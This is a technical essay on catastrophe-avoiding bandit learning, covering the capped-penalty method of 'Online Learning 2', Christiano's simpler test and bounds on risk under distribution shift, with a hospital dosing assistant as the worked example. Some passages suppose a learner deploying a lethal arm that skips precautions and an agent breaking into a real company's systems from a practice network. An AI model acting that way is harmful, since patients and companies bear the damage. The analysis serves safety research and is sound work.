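Suppose some arm has zero risk on every input, every guess has a grain of truth with constant a, and arm j's mean capped payoff is less than ε below the highest of any arm. Then Pⱼ is below τ(ε + b), the cap never affects arm j, and arm j's mean payoff in the original problem is less than ε below the best.

If Pⱼ is zero, the first two claims hold at once, because the arm never receives a penalty. Otherwise the proof goes as follows.

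1. The risk-free arm never receives a penalty and its rewards are never negative, so its mean capped payoff is at least 0. The highest mean capped payoff is then also at least 0, and arm j's is above −ε.

2. Arm j's mean reward is at most b. Its mean capped penalty, Lⱼ, is its mean reward minus its mean capped payoff, so Lⱼ < ε + b.

3. Averaging the capped penalty over q̂ⱼ, and moving q̂ⱼ(x) inside the minimum, gives

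   Lⱼ = Σₓ min{a(ε + b)q̂ⱼ(x), Pⱼqⱼ(x)/τ}

4. The grain-of-truth condition says that a q̂ⱼ(x) ≥ qⱼ(x). Every term in the sum is therefore at least qⱼ(x) min{ε + b, Pⱼ/τ}. The probabilities qⱼ(x) add up to 1, so Lⱼ ≥ min{ε + b, Pⱼ/τ}.

5. By line 2, that minimum is less than ε + b. It must therefore be the other quantity, Pⱼ/τ, which means that Pⱼ < τ(ε + b).

6. A single penalty for arm j is at most aPⱼ/τ, and this is now less than a(ε + b). The cap never binds, so arm j's mean capped payoff equals its mean payoff in the original problem.

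7. Capping a penalty can only raise an arm's score, so the best mean payoff in the original problem is no higher than the best mean capped payoff. Arm j is less than ε below the second of these, and so it is also less than ε below the first.

The size of the cap follows from line 4. In the worst case, the guess produces a dangerous input only 1/a as often as the true risk distribution would. A penalty of a(ε + b) with frequency 1/a lowers the arm's average payoff by ε + b, which cancels the largest possible reward and leaves the average ε below zero. A smaller cap could let a dangerous arm through, while a larger one would widen the range and add steps for no benefit.

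### The dosing assistant again

The plain arm always proposes the usual dose, which is fatal for one prescription in a million. If the learner's guess assigns a probability of 1 percent to the dangerous interaction and spreads the rest over ordinary prescriptions, then a is 100 for this arm.

When the learner draws the interaction, the importance weight is 10⁻⁶/10⁻², or 10⁻⁴, and dividing by τ = 10⁻⁸ gives a penalty of 10,000. The learner draws it 1 percent of the time, so without a cap the average penalty would be 100, which matches 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁸. The cap of 100 × (0.1 + 1) = 110 lowers the average penalty to 1.1 and raises the plain arm's mean payoff from about −99 to about −0.1.

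The checking arm, which looks for the interaction first, still scores 0.9. The plain arm loses a tiny bit of reward on the interaction itself, which puts its score just below −0.1. The gap is a full point, ten times the tolerance, so the learner rejects the plain arm. It would do so even if the only safe alternative earned nothing, because the gap would still be slightly more than the tolerance of 0.1.

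The capped payoff has a range of width 111, and the original payoff has one of about 10⁸. Since the number of steps grows with the square of the range, the saving is

((b + 1/τ)/(b + a(ε + b)))² ≈ (10⁸/111)² ≈ 8 × 10¹¹

The post gives the factor as a(ε + b)/(b + 1/τ), which is inverted and missing the square. The number of draws per arm falls from about 10¹⁹ to about 13 million, which cuts the simulator's running time from 300,000 years to 13 seconds.

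That comparison overstates the capped method's advantage because its baseline is the slow method that uses only the range. The better alternative, the crude test on ordinary prescriptions, took 480 million draws in this example, about 37 times the capped method's 13 million. The capped method's advantage grows as τ shrinks, because its count stays the same.

### Is a simpler test enough?

In the comments on the post, Christiano suggested that repeatedly pulling an arm to verify that it is not catastrophic would give a similar result. He also thought that a linear rather than quadratic dependence on a should be possible, since the target catastrophe probability is zero. If so, he preferred the simplest algorithm that shows the behavior of interest.

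Taylor replied that pulling an arm repeatedly would bring back a dependence on 1/τ, and that the main idea of the post was to replace 1/τ with a. Christiano then explained that he had meant drawing the inputs from q̂, and agreed that random inputs would not help find rare catastrophes.

In his version, if an arm has any risk under p, the inputs on which it is risky have total probability 1 under q, and therefore at least 1/a under q̂. A risky arm passes n draws from q̂ with probability at most (1 − 1/a)ⁿ, which is below exp(−n/a). About a ln(K/δ) draws are enough to expose every risky arm, a number that has no squared terms and does not depend on τ. The learner must also measure the rewards of the arms that pass, using ordinary draws from p, but rewards have a range of only b. The table gives the totals for the dosing assistant, again with δ = 1 percent.

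| Method | Draws per arm | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Average the payoff on inputs from p | about 10¹⁹ | 1/τ² |
| Reject any arm that fails on inputs from p | 480 million | 1/τ |
| Average the capped payoff, with risks from q̂ | 13 million | a² |
| Reject any arm that fails on inputs from q̂, then compare rewards | about 1,800 | a |

The difference between the last two rows matters most when people have to judge the outcomes. At one minute per judgment, 13 million judgments would take one reviewer more than a century of working hours, while 1,800 would take 30 hours. The last row depends on a generous assumption in the model, that the learner observes the risk C itself. A reviewer who saw only whether the patient died would need more draws if the interaction killed one patient in a thousand instead of all of them.

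Taylor replied to the clarified proposal that the capped method is meant to achieve a specific trade-off between reward and catastrophe, while repeated testing is meant to bring the probability of catastrophe to zero. Suppose the checking arm misses the interaction once in a thousand times, and so kills a patient on one prescription in a billion. This lowers its payoff by 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁸ = 0.1, to 0.8. If the only arm with no risk refuses every prescription, repeated testing will probably reject the checking arm and leave the hospital with an assistant that does nothing. The capped method would keep the checking arm. Taylor agreed that the two approaches coincide when τ is zero.

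Christiano's test seems the better choice for the problem as the post describes it. The trade-off can only matter for arms with a catastrophe probability below τ(ε + b), and at τ = 10⁻²⁰ it is hard to see how anyone would establish that an arm's risk was 10⁻²¹ and not zero. The trade-off also gains nothing in the original dosing example, because no arm can earn more than 1 and the checking arm earns 0.9, so choosing the checking arm gives up at most the 0.1 that the learner already tolerates.

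As for the quadratic dependence on a, Taylor said it was "almost certainly unnecessary" and that they had not tried hard to reduce it. Her suggestion was to use the fact that the estimated risk has a low average for the best arms. Lu, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Variance-Dependent Best Arm Identification*, supply a tool of this kind. They did not write about catastrophes, but one of their algorithms finds a nearly best arm with a number of draws per arm of the order of

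σ²/Δ² + W/Δ

times some logarithms, including one in the number of arms. Here σ² is the variance of the arm's payoff, W is the range, and Δ is the arm's distance from the best arm or the tolerance ε, whichever is larger.

A quantity between 0 and c with mean m has variance at most cm. For an arm worth keeping, the cap is a(ε + b) and the mean penalty is below ε + b, so the penalty's variance is at most a(ε + b)². With the dosing numbers, the first term is about 12,000 and the second about 1,100, compared with 111²/0.1², or about 1.2 million, for the original method. Arms with larger penalties can have more variance, but they are also further from the best arm, and the count for them is still linear in a. A learner can therefore have the trade-off with a count that grows linearly in a rather than quadratically.

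### Knowing p and guessing q

The results so far assume, among other things, that the learner knows p, which is a demanding assumption. A learner can explore on ordinary inputs if it can sample from p, but to compute an importance weight it needs the value of p(x′) for an input that may be extremely rare. A hospital could let the learner sample from an archive of 100,000 old prescriptions, but nine times out of ten such an archive would not contain the interaction, and the learner would need another source for its frequency. The theorem also limits the probability of catastrophe only under p, so if p is wrong, the limit may not hold for the inputs the learner actually receives.

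This problem affects Christiano's test less because the test computes no weights for the risk. It needs p only to compare rewards, and samples from p are enough for that. But p still matters indirectly, because the grain-of-truth condition refers to q, which depends on p.

A guess that spreads its weight evenly over finitely many inputs always has a grain of truth, where a is at most the number of inputs. Exploring on p also fits the definition, where a is at most 1/Pᵢ. The condition is therefore useful only if a is small enough. In the dosing example, by Carey and Taylor's count of its steps, the capped method beats the crude test on ordinary prescriptions only if a is below about 600.

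For example, a hospital that stocks 1,000 medicines has 499,500 possible pairs. If the learner knew only that one of these pairs was dangerous and sampled them evenly, *a* would be about 500,000. The capped method would need around 3 × 10¹⁴ draws per arm, and Christiano's test would need about 2.6 million. If the danger lay in a combination of three medicines, there would be 166 million possibilities, and even Christiano's test would be slower when sampling them evenly than when sampling ordinary prescriptions. For a system that reads free text, sampling evenly from all possible inputs is hopeless. A small *a* therefore means that somebody already has a good idea of where each arm is likely to fail.

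The learner does not have to know in advance who that person is. Suppose a pharmacist and a toxicologist each propose a list of dangerous prescriptions, and only one list is good. The learner can draw from each list half the time, which makes *a* at most twice what it would be with the good list alone. With ten lists, *a* is at most ten times as large. The condition is therefore easier to meet than if the learner had to pick the right list, provided that at least one list covers every dangerous input.

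The guess must also be good for every arm, including arms that fail in unusual ways. Exploration removes the arms whose failures the guess covers. If one of a thousand arms has a failure that the guess misses, and a slightly higher reward because it skips some precaution, the learner will select that arm. A guess that works for 999 of the 1,000 arms can therefore give no protection. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that it may be very difficult to find a guess with a grain of truth for all arms and all inputs.

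The post compares its grain-of-truth condition to one in Christiano's work on active learning, in which a learner chooses the cases on which it asks for feedback. *Active learning for opaque predictors* describes a predictor that gives equal weight to two hypotheses, the intended model of its surroundings and one in which an adversary is simulating it. The hypotheses disagree in only a few strategically chosen situations. Feedback on any one of these would eliminate the wrong hypothesis, so the problem is to find one before the predictor makes many decisions. Under the grain-of-truth condition, this search is already mostly done, because dangerous inputs are guaranteed to turn up at least once in every *a* draws or so.

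Suppose the learner wrongly believes that a is 100, when its guess gives the interaction a probability of only 0.1 percent and the true value of a is therefore 1,000. The cap stays at 110, and the plain arm's average penalty falls to 0.11. Its mean capped payoff is then 0.89, almost the same as the checking arm's 0.9, so the learner may well choose the plain arm, whose real payoff is −99.

The learner could notice this mistake. It would have seen the plain arm kill about 13,000 simulated patients in 13 million draws, with the penalty reaching the cap every time. According to line 6 of the proof, the cap never binds for an acceptable arm. If it binds even once for the arm the learner is about to deploy, either an assumption is false or the estimates are off by more than they should be. This check requires nothing extra, but it only works for dangerous inputs that the learner has drawn. If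 the guess leaves out the interaction altogether, the plain arm kills no simulated patients during exploration.

### Having a safe arm to choose

The proof uses the risk-free arm only in line 1, to ensure that the best capped payoff is at least zero. An arm with a small risk would also work if its mean payoff were not negative. For example, the theorem would still hold if a checking arm with a reward of 0.9 killed on up to nine prescriptions in a billion. Shah objected to Christiano's original problem because perfect safety may be impossible, but this objection has less force against the weaker requirement here.

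If every arm is too dangerous to satisfy even that assumption, the capped payoff is a poor guide to which one is least bad. Suppose the learner has only the plain arm and a careless arm that kills on a type of prescription making up 1 percent of the total, and the guess for the careless arm draws that type 1 percent of the time. The penalty for that type would be 10⁸ without the cap and is 110 with it, so the careless arm's average penalty is 1.1, the same as the plain arm's. The careless arm kills ten thousand times as many patients, but the two scores are so close that a small difference in reward would decide between them. If the best score is clearly below zero, the developers know that no arm satisfies the assumption, and they should deploy nothing if they have that option.

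*Online Learning 3* notes that many AI systems can avoid catastrophes by remaining inert, but that self-driving cars and spy drones cannot. A car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. For the dosing assistant, refusing to propose a dose is safe if a doctor is available to take over, but it could be fatal if the patient needs an injection within minutes. The oracle would therefore have to count deaths from refusal as catastrophes, or else the learner would treat an arm that never acts as risk-free.

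### Keeping exploration harmless

The method makes the learner cause catastrophes as often as it can during exploration. In 13 million draws at a rate of 1 percent, the plain arm proposes about 130,000 lethal doses. The same number of draws from ordinary prescriptions would have produced about 13. None of these lethal doses count toward the learner's regret, because the model assigns no loss to anything before deployment.

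That assumption fails if the test environment is less isolated than its developers believe. Suppose a developer tests how well an agent can break into computers, using a practice network that someone has connected to the internet by mistake. The agent could then break into a real company's systems while the developer still considers the session exploration. No later decision about which policy to deploy could undo the intrusion. The theorem would still hold, but it would not protect the company, because its guarantee starts only after exploration.

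We can judge from the theorem's numbers how good the isolation would have to be. The theorem allows a chosen arm a catastrophe probability of up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, or about one death in the next hundred million prescriptions. If one in 100,000 of the plain arm's test doses reached a real pharmacy by mistake, and nobody there caught it, exploration would already have killed one or two people. Christiano's test carries much less of this risk because it can stop testing an arm at the first failure, so each rejected arm proposes one lethal dose instead of 130,000.

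## How far can a wrong deployment distribution raise the risk?

The capped method can show that a dosing assistant kills at most about one patient per hundred million prescriptions, provided the prescriptions follow p, the distribution the learner expects. After the hospital moves the assistant to another ward, the prescriptions follow a different distribution, p\*. Let P and P\* be an arm's catastrophe probabilities under p and p\*. If the developers know how much the two distributions differ, they can derive a limit on P\* from a limit on P, but how tight the limit on P\* is depends greatly on how they measure the difference.

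The bounds that compare only p and p\* assume that the risk function C stays the same, so they don't cover a change like the stronger tablets.

### Four measures of the mismatch

The largest density ratio, B, gives the simplest bound. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) gives

P\* = Σ p\*(x)C(x) = Σ [p\*(x)/p(x)] p(x)C(x) ≤ BP

If no input is more than B times as common as before, catastrophes are at most B times as common too.

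The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of |p\*(x) − p(x)| over all inputs. A catastrophe is an event, so

P\* ≤ P + TV

The Rényi divergences are a family of measures, one for each order α. For α above 1,

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) ln Σ p\*(x)[p\*(x)/p(x)]^(α−1)

One can think of exp(D_α) as an average density ratio over the deployment inputs, in which a higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios. As α grows, exp(D_α) approaches B. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a bound that for catastrophe probabilities becomes

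P\* ≤ (P exp(D_α))^((α−1)/α)

Their proof uses Hölder's inequality, which for α = 2 is the more familiar Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In that case exp(D₂) equals 1 + χ², where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the sum of (p\*(x) − p(x))²/p(x), or equivalently the variance of the density ratio under p. Splitting each term of P\* into two factors gives

P\* = Σ [p\*(x)/√p(x)][√p(x) C(x)] ≤ √(Σ p\*(x)²/p(x)) √(Σ p(x)C(x)²) ≤ √((1 + χ²)P)

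The last step holds because C is at most 1, so C² is at most C.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the deployment inputs, Σ p\*(x) ln(p\*(x)/p(x)). It is the limit of D_α as α approaches 1, but the Rényi bound is useless there because its exponent goes to zero. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) explains that lowering the order α shrinks both the divergence, which tightens the bound, and the exponent, which loosens it.

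A different argument gives a better bound from KL. Merging inputs into groups can never increase the divergence between two distributions, a property that *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) calls the data processing inequality. If we merge everything into two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, we get

P\* ln(P\*/P) + (1 − P\*) ln((1 − P\*)/(1 − P)) ≤ KL

The bound is the largest P\* that satisfies this. It has no simple formula, but a computer finds it at once.

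The table applies the four bounds to an arm with P = 10⁻⁸, and to a much safer one.

| Measure | Assumed value | Limit on P\* if P = 10⁻⁸ | Limit on P\* if P = 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| KL divergence | 0.1 | 0.8 percent | 0.26 percent |
| Total variation distance | 0.01 | 1 percent | 1 percent |

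Under p, an arm with P = 10⁻⁸ kills one patient in 100 million prescriptions on average. Under p\*, the same number of prescriptions could kill up to 10 patients if the shift is bounded by density ratio, 14,000 if by chi-squared, about 800,000 if by KL, and a million if by total variation. Making the arm a trillion times safer under p lowers the maximum number of deaths by a factor of only three under the KL bound and leaves it practically unchanged under the total variation bound.

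### Why small averages allow large risks

Better proofs could not lower these limits much. Mansour and colleagues constructed a distribution that nearly reaches their bound. For P = 10⁻⁸ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, it makes the inputs on which the arm fails 10,000 times as common and everything else very slightly rarer. P\* is then 10⁻⁴, so the limit in the table is too high by a factor of only 1.4. For total variation, the worst case is that one prescription in a hundred changes from an ordinary one to a fatal one and the other 99 stay the same.

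Total variation, chi-squared and KL all add up differences over the whole distribution, so inputs that make up a hundred-millionth of the total contribute almost nothing, even after they become much more common. The density ratio is a maximum, so a given proportional increase counts the same for a rare input as for a common one. Of the four measures, only a fixed density ratio limits how many times more common a catastrophe can become, however rare it was to begin with.

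The other measures would work if the developers could show that their values were small enough. Suppose an arm has P = 10⁻⁸ and the hospital wants P\* to be at most 10⁻⁷. A density ratio of up to 10 is acceptable, but the total variation distance would have to be at most 9 × 10⁻⁸, the KL divergence at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, and chi-squared at most about 8 × 10⁻⁷. (The chi-squared figure uses the exact worst case, P + √(χ²P(1 − P)), because the simpler formula gives 10⁻⁴ even when the two distributions are identical.) An ordinary comparison of two wards' records would not detect differences this small.

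Repeated shifts widen the difference. If the hospital moves the assistant twice, with a density ratio of at most 10 each time, P\* is at most 10⁻⁶. With a chi-squared divergence of 1 each time, the limit rises from 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ after the first move to 1.7 percent after the second. The bound also loosens when a learner has only an approximate model of the distribution it trained on. For α = 2, Mansour and colleagues' bound for this case depends on the fourth root of the original error, and the fourth root of 10⁻⁸ is 1 percent.

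### When the largest ratio is infinite

The density ratio can also greatly overstate the risk. Suppose the assistant makes a fatal error only when a patient's potassium level is more than 5.6 standard deviations above the average. If levels follow a bell curve, this happens to about one patient in a hundred million. In the new ward, the average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher and the spread is the same. The catastrophe probability rises only from 10⁻⁸ to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. But the ratio of the two curves grows without limit as the level rises, so B is infinite and gives no bound.

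In *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019) study how much the probability of a rare event depends on the details of a model. They calculate the Rényi bound for every order and keep the lowest. In the potassium example, the best order is about 61, which gives a bound very close to the true value.

| Measure | Value for the potassium shift | Limit on P\* |
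|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.04 | 4 percent |
| KL divergence | 0.005 | 0.05 percent |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Rényi divergence of order 61 | 0.30 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Largest density ratio | infinite | none |

Dupuis and colleagues also study very small shifts. They define the sensitivity of a rare event as the relative change in its probability P per unit change in a parameter, such as the average potassium level in standard deviations. The standard bound on sensitivity, the Cramér–Rao inequality, has a factor of 1/√P, which they call "rather useless" for rare events. In the potassium example, the standard bound is 10,000, their own bound of √(2 ln(1/P)) is about 6.1, and the true sensitivity is about 5.8.

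A developer can sometimes show that a rare event stays rare without bounding the density ratio. But a divergence of order 61 depends on the average of the 60th power of the ratio, and patients with extreme potassium levels dominate that average, so nobody could estimate it from ordinary records. In the example, its value comes entirely from the assumption that potassium levels in both wards follow a bell curve out to six standard deviations and beyond. If the new ward also treats a few patients with kidney failure, that assumption is false at the extreme levels where the assistant fails. Dupuis and colleagues note that their method gives no information once the KL divergence exceeds ln(1/P), which is 18.4 for P = 10⁻⁸. A much smaller divergence can still allow an unacceptable risk if the developer knows only the KL divergence.

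### Inputs outside the support

Now suppose that a share s of the new ward's prescriptions are for drugs to which p gives zero probability, so P contains no information about how an arm handles them. If the density ratio on the familiar prescriptions is at most B, then

P\* ≤ BP + s

Nobody can lower the last term without other evidence about the new drugs. If one prescription in 10,000 is for a new drug, the limit on P\* is at least 10⁻⁴, however safe the arm was in exploration. To keep the total at 10⁻⁷, fewer than one prescription in ten million could be for a new drug. B, chi-squared and KL are infinite when p\* extends beyond the support of p. Total variation stays finite, but it is always at least s, so the limit it gives is no better.

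A good guess at the dangerous inputs does not by itself solve this problem. Suppose a toxicologist adds the new drug to q̂, the distribution from which the learner explores. The learner then draws the drug, and the plain arm's usual dose kills the simulated patient. The capped method from *Online Learning 2* multiplies the observed risk by p(x)/q̂(x). Since p(x) is zero for the new drug, the penalty is also zero, and the death does not change the plain arm's score.

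A very low probability has almost the same effect as zero. If the drug has probability 10⁻¹² under p and its true share is 10⁻⁴, the plain arm's average penalty for it is 10⁻¹²/10⁻⁸, or one ten-thousandth of a point. Christiano's simpler test does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on how common an input is.

Carey and Taylor's method can also avoid the problem if the learner deliberately gives unfamiliar inputs some probability in p. If the new drug has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the average penalty before the cap is 100, which is more than enough for rejection. The density ratio for the drug is also 100, and therefore finite. But this works only if somebody has thought of the drug, and the learner will also reject arms for failures on drugs that the ward never uses.

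Exploring in several hospitals can also widen the support. If an arm's catastrophe probability is at most 10⁻⁸ at each of five hospitals, it is at most 10⁻⁸ for any mixture of their patients, because an average can't exceed its largest part. Mansour and colleagues show that if the deployment distribution is not such a mixture, the relevant mismatch is its divergence from the closest mixture, which can be much smaller than its divergence from any single hospital.

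They also considered developers who have a separate policy for each source. Simply averaging the policies can give an error rate of one half even when every policy is perfect on its own source. They instead combined the policies by giving each one more weight on inputs that are more common in its own source. The combined policy's error on any mixture of the sources is then no higher than the highest error of a single policy on its own source.

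### What carries over to deployment

*Online Learning 2* does not work out what its theorem implies when p is wrong, but the following results take only a few steps to derive.

The theorem shows that the chosen arm has P < τ(ε + b), where τ is the risk tolerance, ε the allowed regret and b the largest possible reward. If the density ratio is at most B, then P\* < Bτ(ε + b). A learner that knows B can remove the extra factor by using a risk tolerance of τ/B during exploration. The theorem then gives P < (τ/B)(ε + b), and so

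P\* ≤ BP < τ(ε + b)

This is the same limit under p\* that the original theorem gave under p. Lowering the risk tolerance doesn't lengthen exploration, because the theorem's number of steps doesn't depend on it. With B = 10, the dosing assistant would explore with a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ instead of 10⁻⁸ and still need about 13 million draws per arm. By contrast, testing on ordinary prescriptions and rejecting any arm that fails would take 4.8 billion draws, ten times as many as before.

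However, the smaller tolerance may rule out a useful arm. For example, the imperfect checking arm earns 0.9 and kills one patient in a billion prescriptions. The smaller tolerance lowers its payoff from 0.8 to 0.9 − 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁹ = −0.1, so the learner would prefer an arm that refuses every prescription. That is the right decision if the checking arm's errors become ten times as common in the new ward, but it wastes a useful arm if they don't.

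As B grows, τ/B approaches zero, and the capped method becomes Christiano's test, which accepts only arms with no risk. The developers don't need to know B for such arms, because if P is zero, the arm is safe on every input in the support of p, and P\* is also zero for any p\* within that support. This is another reason to prefer the simpler test when p is uncertain. However, the test relies heavily on the grain of truth, because q̂ must expose every arm that fails on even one input of negligible probability.

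Even with the same adjustment, an arm that was near-optimal during exploration can be far from optimal in the new ward. Suppose two arms never cause a catastrophe. One earns 1 on each adult's prescription and 0 on each child's, because it passes all children to a doctor. The other is slower and earns 0.8 on every prescription. When 10 percent of patients are children, the first arm earns 0.9 on average and the learner chooses it. In a ward where 60 percent are children, it earns 0.4 and the other still earns 0.8. The regret is therefore 0.4, even though the density ratio is only 6 and the risk is zero.

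The density ratio limits risk because risk is never negative, so no input can have a negative risk that cancels a high risk on another. The difference in reward between two arms, however, can be positive on some inputs and negative on others, so its average may be small even when the individual differences are large. If the average reward gap between the chosen arm and some other arm is below ε under p, the density ratio guarantees only that the gap is below Bε + (B − 1)b under p\*. When B is 2 or more, this bound is no better than b, the largest possible gap.

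Total variation is much more useful for bounding rewards than for bounding risk. The difference between two arms' rewards lies between −b and b, so changing the distribution can change its average by at most 2b × TV. With the adjusted risk tolerance, the chosen arm's payoff under p\* is therefore less than ε + 2b × TV below that of the best risk-free arm. For ε = 0.1, b = 1 and a total variation distance of 0.01, the limit is 0.12. If the developers knew only that distance, they could not rule out a million deaths in 100 million prescriptions. They therefore need different evidence for the two goals. The reward goal lacks a good guarantee, but low rewards, unlike deaths, can be repaired, since the hospital can notice them after deployment and retrain.

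### Bounds designed for average accuracy

Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of learning in one setting for use in another, usually want to know how much a classifier's average error will rise. The simplest bound on the new error in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) is the sum of three terms: the old error, twice the total variation distance, and the average difference between the correct answers in the two settings. Because of the last term, this bound covers the stronger tablets, unlike bounds based only on p and p\*.

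Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Their main theorem therefore looks only at events in which two of the available classifiers would disagree. Developers can estimate the largest difference in the probabilities of these events from unlabelled inputs. The new error is then at most

old error + half the estimated divergence + 4√((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ

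Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension d measures how many different patterns of answers the classifiers can produce, and λ is the lowest combined error that any one of them achieves over both settings. If λ is large, no available classifier does well in both settings, and training in the first is unlikely to produce one that does well in the second.

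For a simple class with d = 10, a million inputs from each setting and δ = 5 percent, the square-root term alone adds about 7 percentage points. A bound of 9 percent instead of 2 percent would still be useful to the owner of a spam filter. For the dosing assistant, those 7 points are seven million times the original risk of 10⁻⁸. Reducing the square-root term to 10⁻⁸ would take more than 10²⁰ inputs, and the bound would still include the divergence and λ.

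Importance weighting avoids some of these terms when the developers know the density ratio for every input, not just its maximum. With weights of p\*(x)/p(x), the estimate is unbiased, and the remaining question is how far off it may be. In Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, one version of the answer for m labelled examples is

P\* ≤ weighted failure rate + 2B ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2(1 + χ²) ln(1/δ)/m)

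Suppose an arm never fails in a million trials, the largest ratio is 10, chi-squared is 1 and δ is 5 percent. The bound is then about 0.35 percent, nearly all of it from the square-root term. Reducing that term to 10⁻⁷ would take about 10¹⁵ trials.

The general theorem can give a tighter bound than this version because it allows a choice of Rényi order. At the highest order, the quantity under the square root becomes proportional to P\*. With no failures, solving for P\* gives an upper bound of about 3.2B ln(1/δ)/m, so a billion trials are enough to bound P\* by 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the rule of three by B is more direct and gives 3B/m, which needs 300 million trials. This is fewer than importance weighting needs, and it doesn't require the ratio for each input. When the catastrophe is rare, a developer who has seen no failures and has a trustworthy B therefore gains nothing from the weighting.

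Cortes and colleagues also tested weights with no upper limit. When the training inputs had 0.3 times the spread of the test inputs, the learned classifier was wrong close to half the time, even with 5,000 examples. With 0.75 times the spread, it learned fairly quickly. When the spread of the training inputs is too narrow, a sample contains very few of the outlying cases that matter in the test, and those few receive such large weights that they determine the result. Cortes and colleagues prove a guarantee for unlimited weights with finite variance, but its error term shrinks only as m^(−3/8), where m is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, reducing that term to 10⁻⁷ would take more than 10¹⁸ examples.

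### Software tested under a different profile

Engineers who test safety software have a more practical version of the same problem. The computer that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails in at most one in a thousand. The usual calculation assumes that each kind of emergency is as common in the tests as in real operation. Bishop and Povyakalo remove this assumption in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016).

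They sort the emergencies into classes. Let class i have nᵢ tests, a share p\*ᵢ of real emergencies and an unknown failure probability fᵢ. The chance that all the tests succeed is at most exp(−Σ nᵢfᵢ). For a clean record to have a chance of at least δ, Σ nᵢfᵢ must therefore be at most ln(1/δ). This works like a budget for undetected failures, and the most harmful way to spend it is on the class with the most real emergencies per test. The probability of failure in operation is then at most

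max(p\*ᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/δ)

If the tests match real operation, this limit is the rule of three. Otherwise it is larger by a factor of S, where S is the largest ratio of a class's share in operation to its share in the tests. S is the density ratio B calculated for classes instead of single inputs. A class with no tests uses none of the budget, so the worst case counts every emergency in it as a failure. The drug outside the support of p has the same effect.

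In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes of emergency, which gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of one failure in a thousand. Only six of the tests belong to the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2 percent of emergencies to 10.2 percent, a factor of S = 51, the limit on the failure rate rises to about 5 percent. An exact calculation gives 4 percent, close to the simple formula's result.

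Extra tests can prevent most of this increase. If any one class may grow by up to 10 percentage points, adding 300 tests to the rarest class reduces the worst case to 2.3 times the original limit. Adding 300 to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the risk within the original limit for any such change. This is similar to exploring on q̂, because the engineers test some classes more than they expect to need. But the engineers need to know only how much each class might grow, whereas the learner has to guess where each arm fails.

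Testing every class equally often limits the failure rate for any mixture of the classes, since no class can make up more than 100% of the emergencies. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) found that for some programs, one can use how often each part of the code runs to calculate a maximum failure rate that holds for any change in use. For the dosing assistant, the classes might be the 499,500 possible pairs from a stock of 1,000 medicines. With 30 million successful tests of each pair, its failure rate would be at most 10⁻⁷ in any ward that prescribes only such pairs. That is about 15 trillion tests, which would take a simulator about six months at a million tests per second.

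This guarantee assumes that the mix of cases within each class stays the same. Suppose a pair of medicines is harmless for adults and lethal for newborns, and newborns make up one in a billion of the test cases for that pair. Thirty million tests would probably include none of them. If the pair is as common in a maternity ward as it was in testing, its class ratio is 1, even if half of the patients who receive it there are newborns. Merging inputs into classes can lower the largest ratio but never raise it, so S may be small even when B is very large.

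## Can the mismatch be measured?

The bound P\* ≤ BP is only as reliable as the developers' figure for B, the largest density ratio between deployment and exploration. A hospital can gather some evidence about B before the assistant proposes any doses in the new ward. Doctors there were already writing prescriptions, so the hospital can collect a sample from p\* and compare it with the old ward's records. These prescriptions are unlabelled, meaning that nobody has judged which doses would be safe for them.

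### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

The usual way to estimate a density ratio is to train a classifier to guess which sample an input came from. For the hospital, the steps are as follows.

1. Take equally many prescriptions from both wards and mark each one "old" or "new".
2. Train a classifier to output g(x), the probability that prescription x came from the new ward.
3. By Bayes' theorem, a perfect classifier would output g(x) = p\*(x)/(p\*(x) + p(x)).
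4. Rearranging gives p\*(x)/p(x) = g(x)/(1 − g(x)), which is the classifier's odds that x is new.

The dangerous interaction is ten times as common in the new ward, so a perfect classifier would output 10/11 for it, and the odds would be 10. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) cites versions of this method going back to 1998. According to *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024), any kind of classifier works, but its derivation assumes that the support of p\* lies within the support of p.

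A real classifier learns from a limited sample of prescriptions. In 100,000 prescriptions from each ward, the interaction would appear about once in the new sample and would probably be missing from the old one. The classifier's output for it would then depend mostly on what it had learned about other prescriptions. Getting the interaction right would also barely reduce the training loss. If the wards are otherwise alike, a classifier that can't tell them apart has an average logarithmic loss of 0.69, and learning the correct odds for the interaction would lower this by about 0.000002.

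If the hospital already suspects the interaction, it can count cases. To estimate the ratio with a standard error of about 20 percent, it would need 25 million prescriptions from each ward, enough for the old sample to contain about 25 cases. Finding B is harder, since B is the maximum over all inputs. Among hundreds of thousands of rare pairs of medicines, some will appear three times in one sample and never in the other by chance, so the largest ratio in the data will be infinite.

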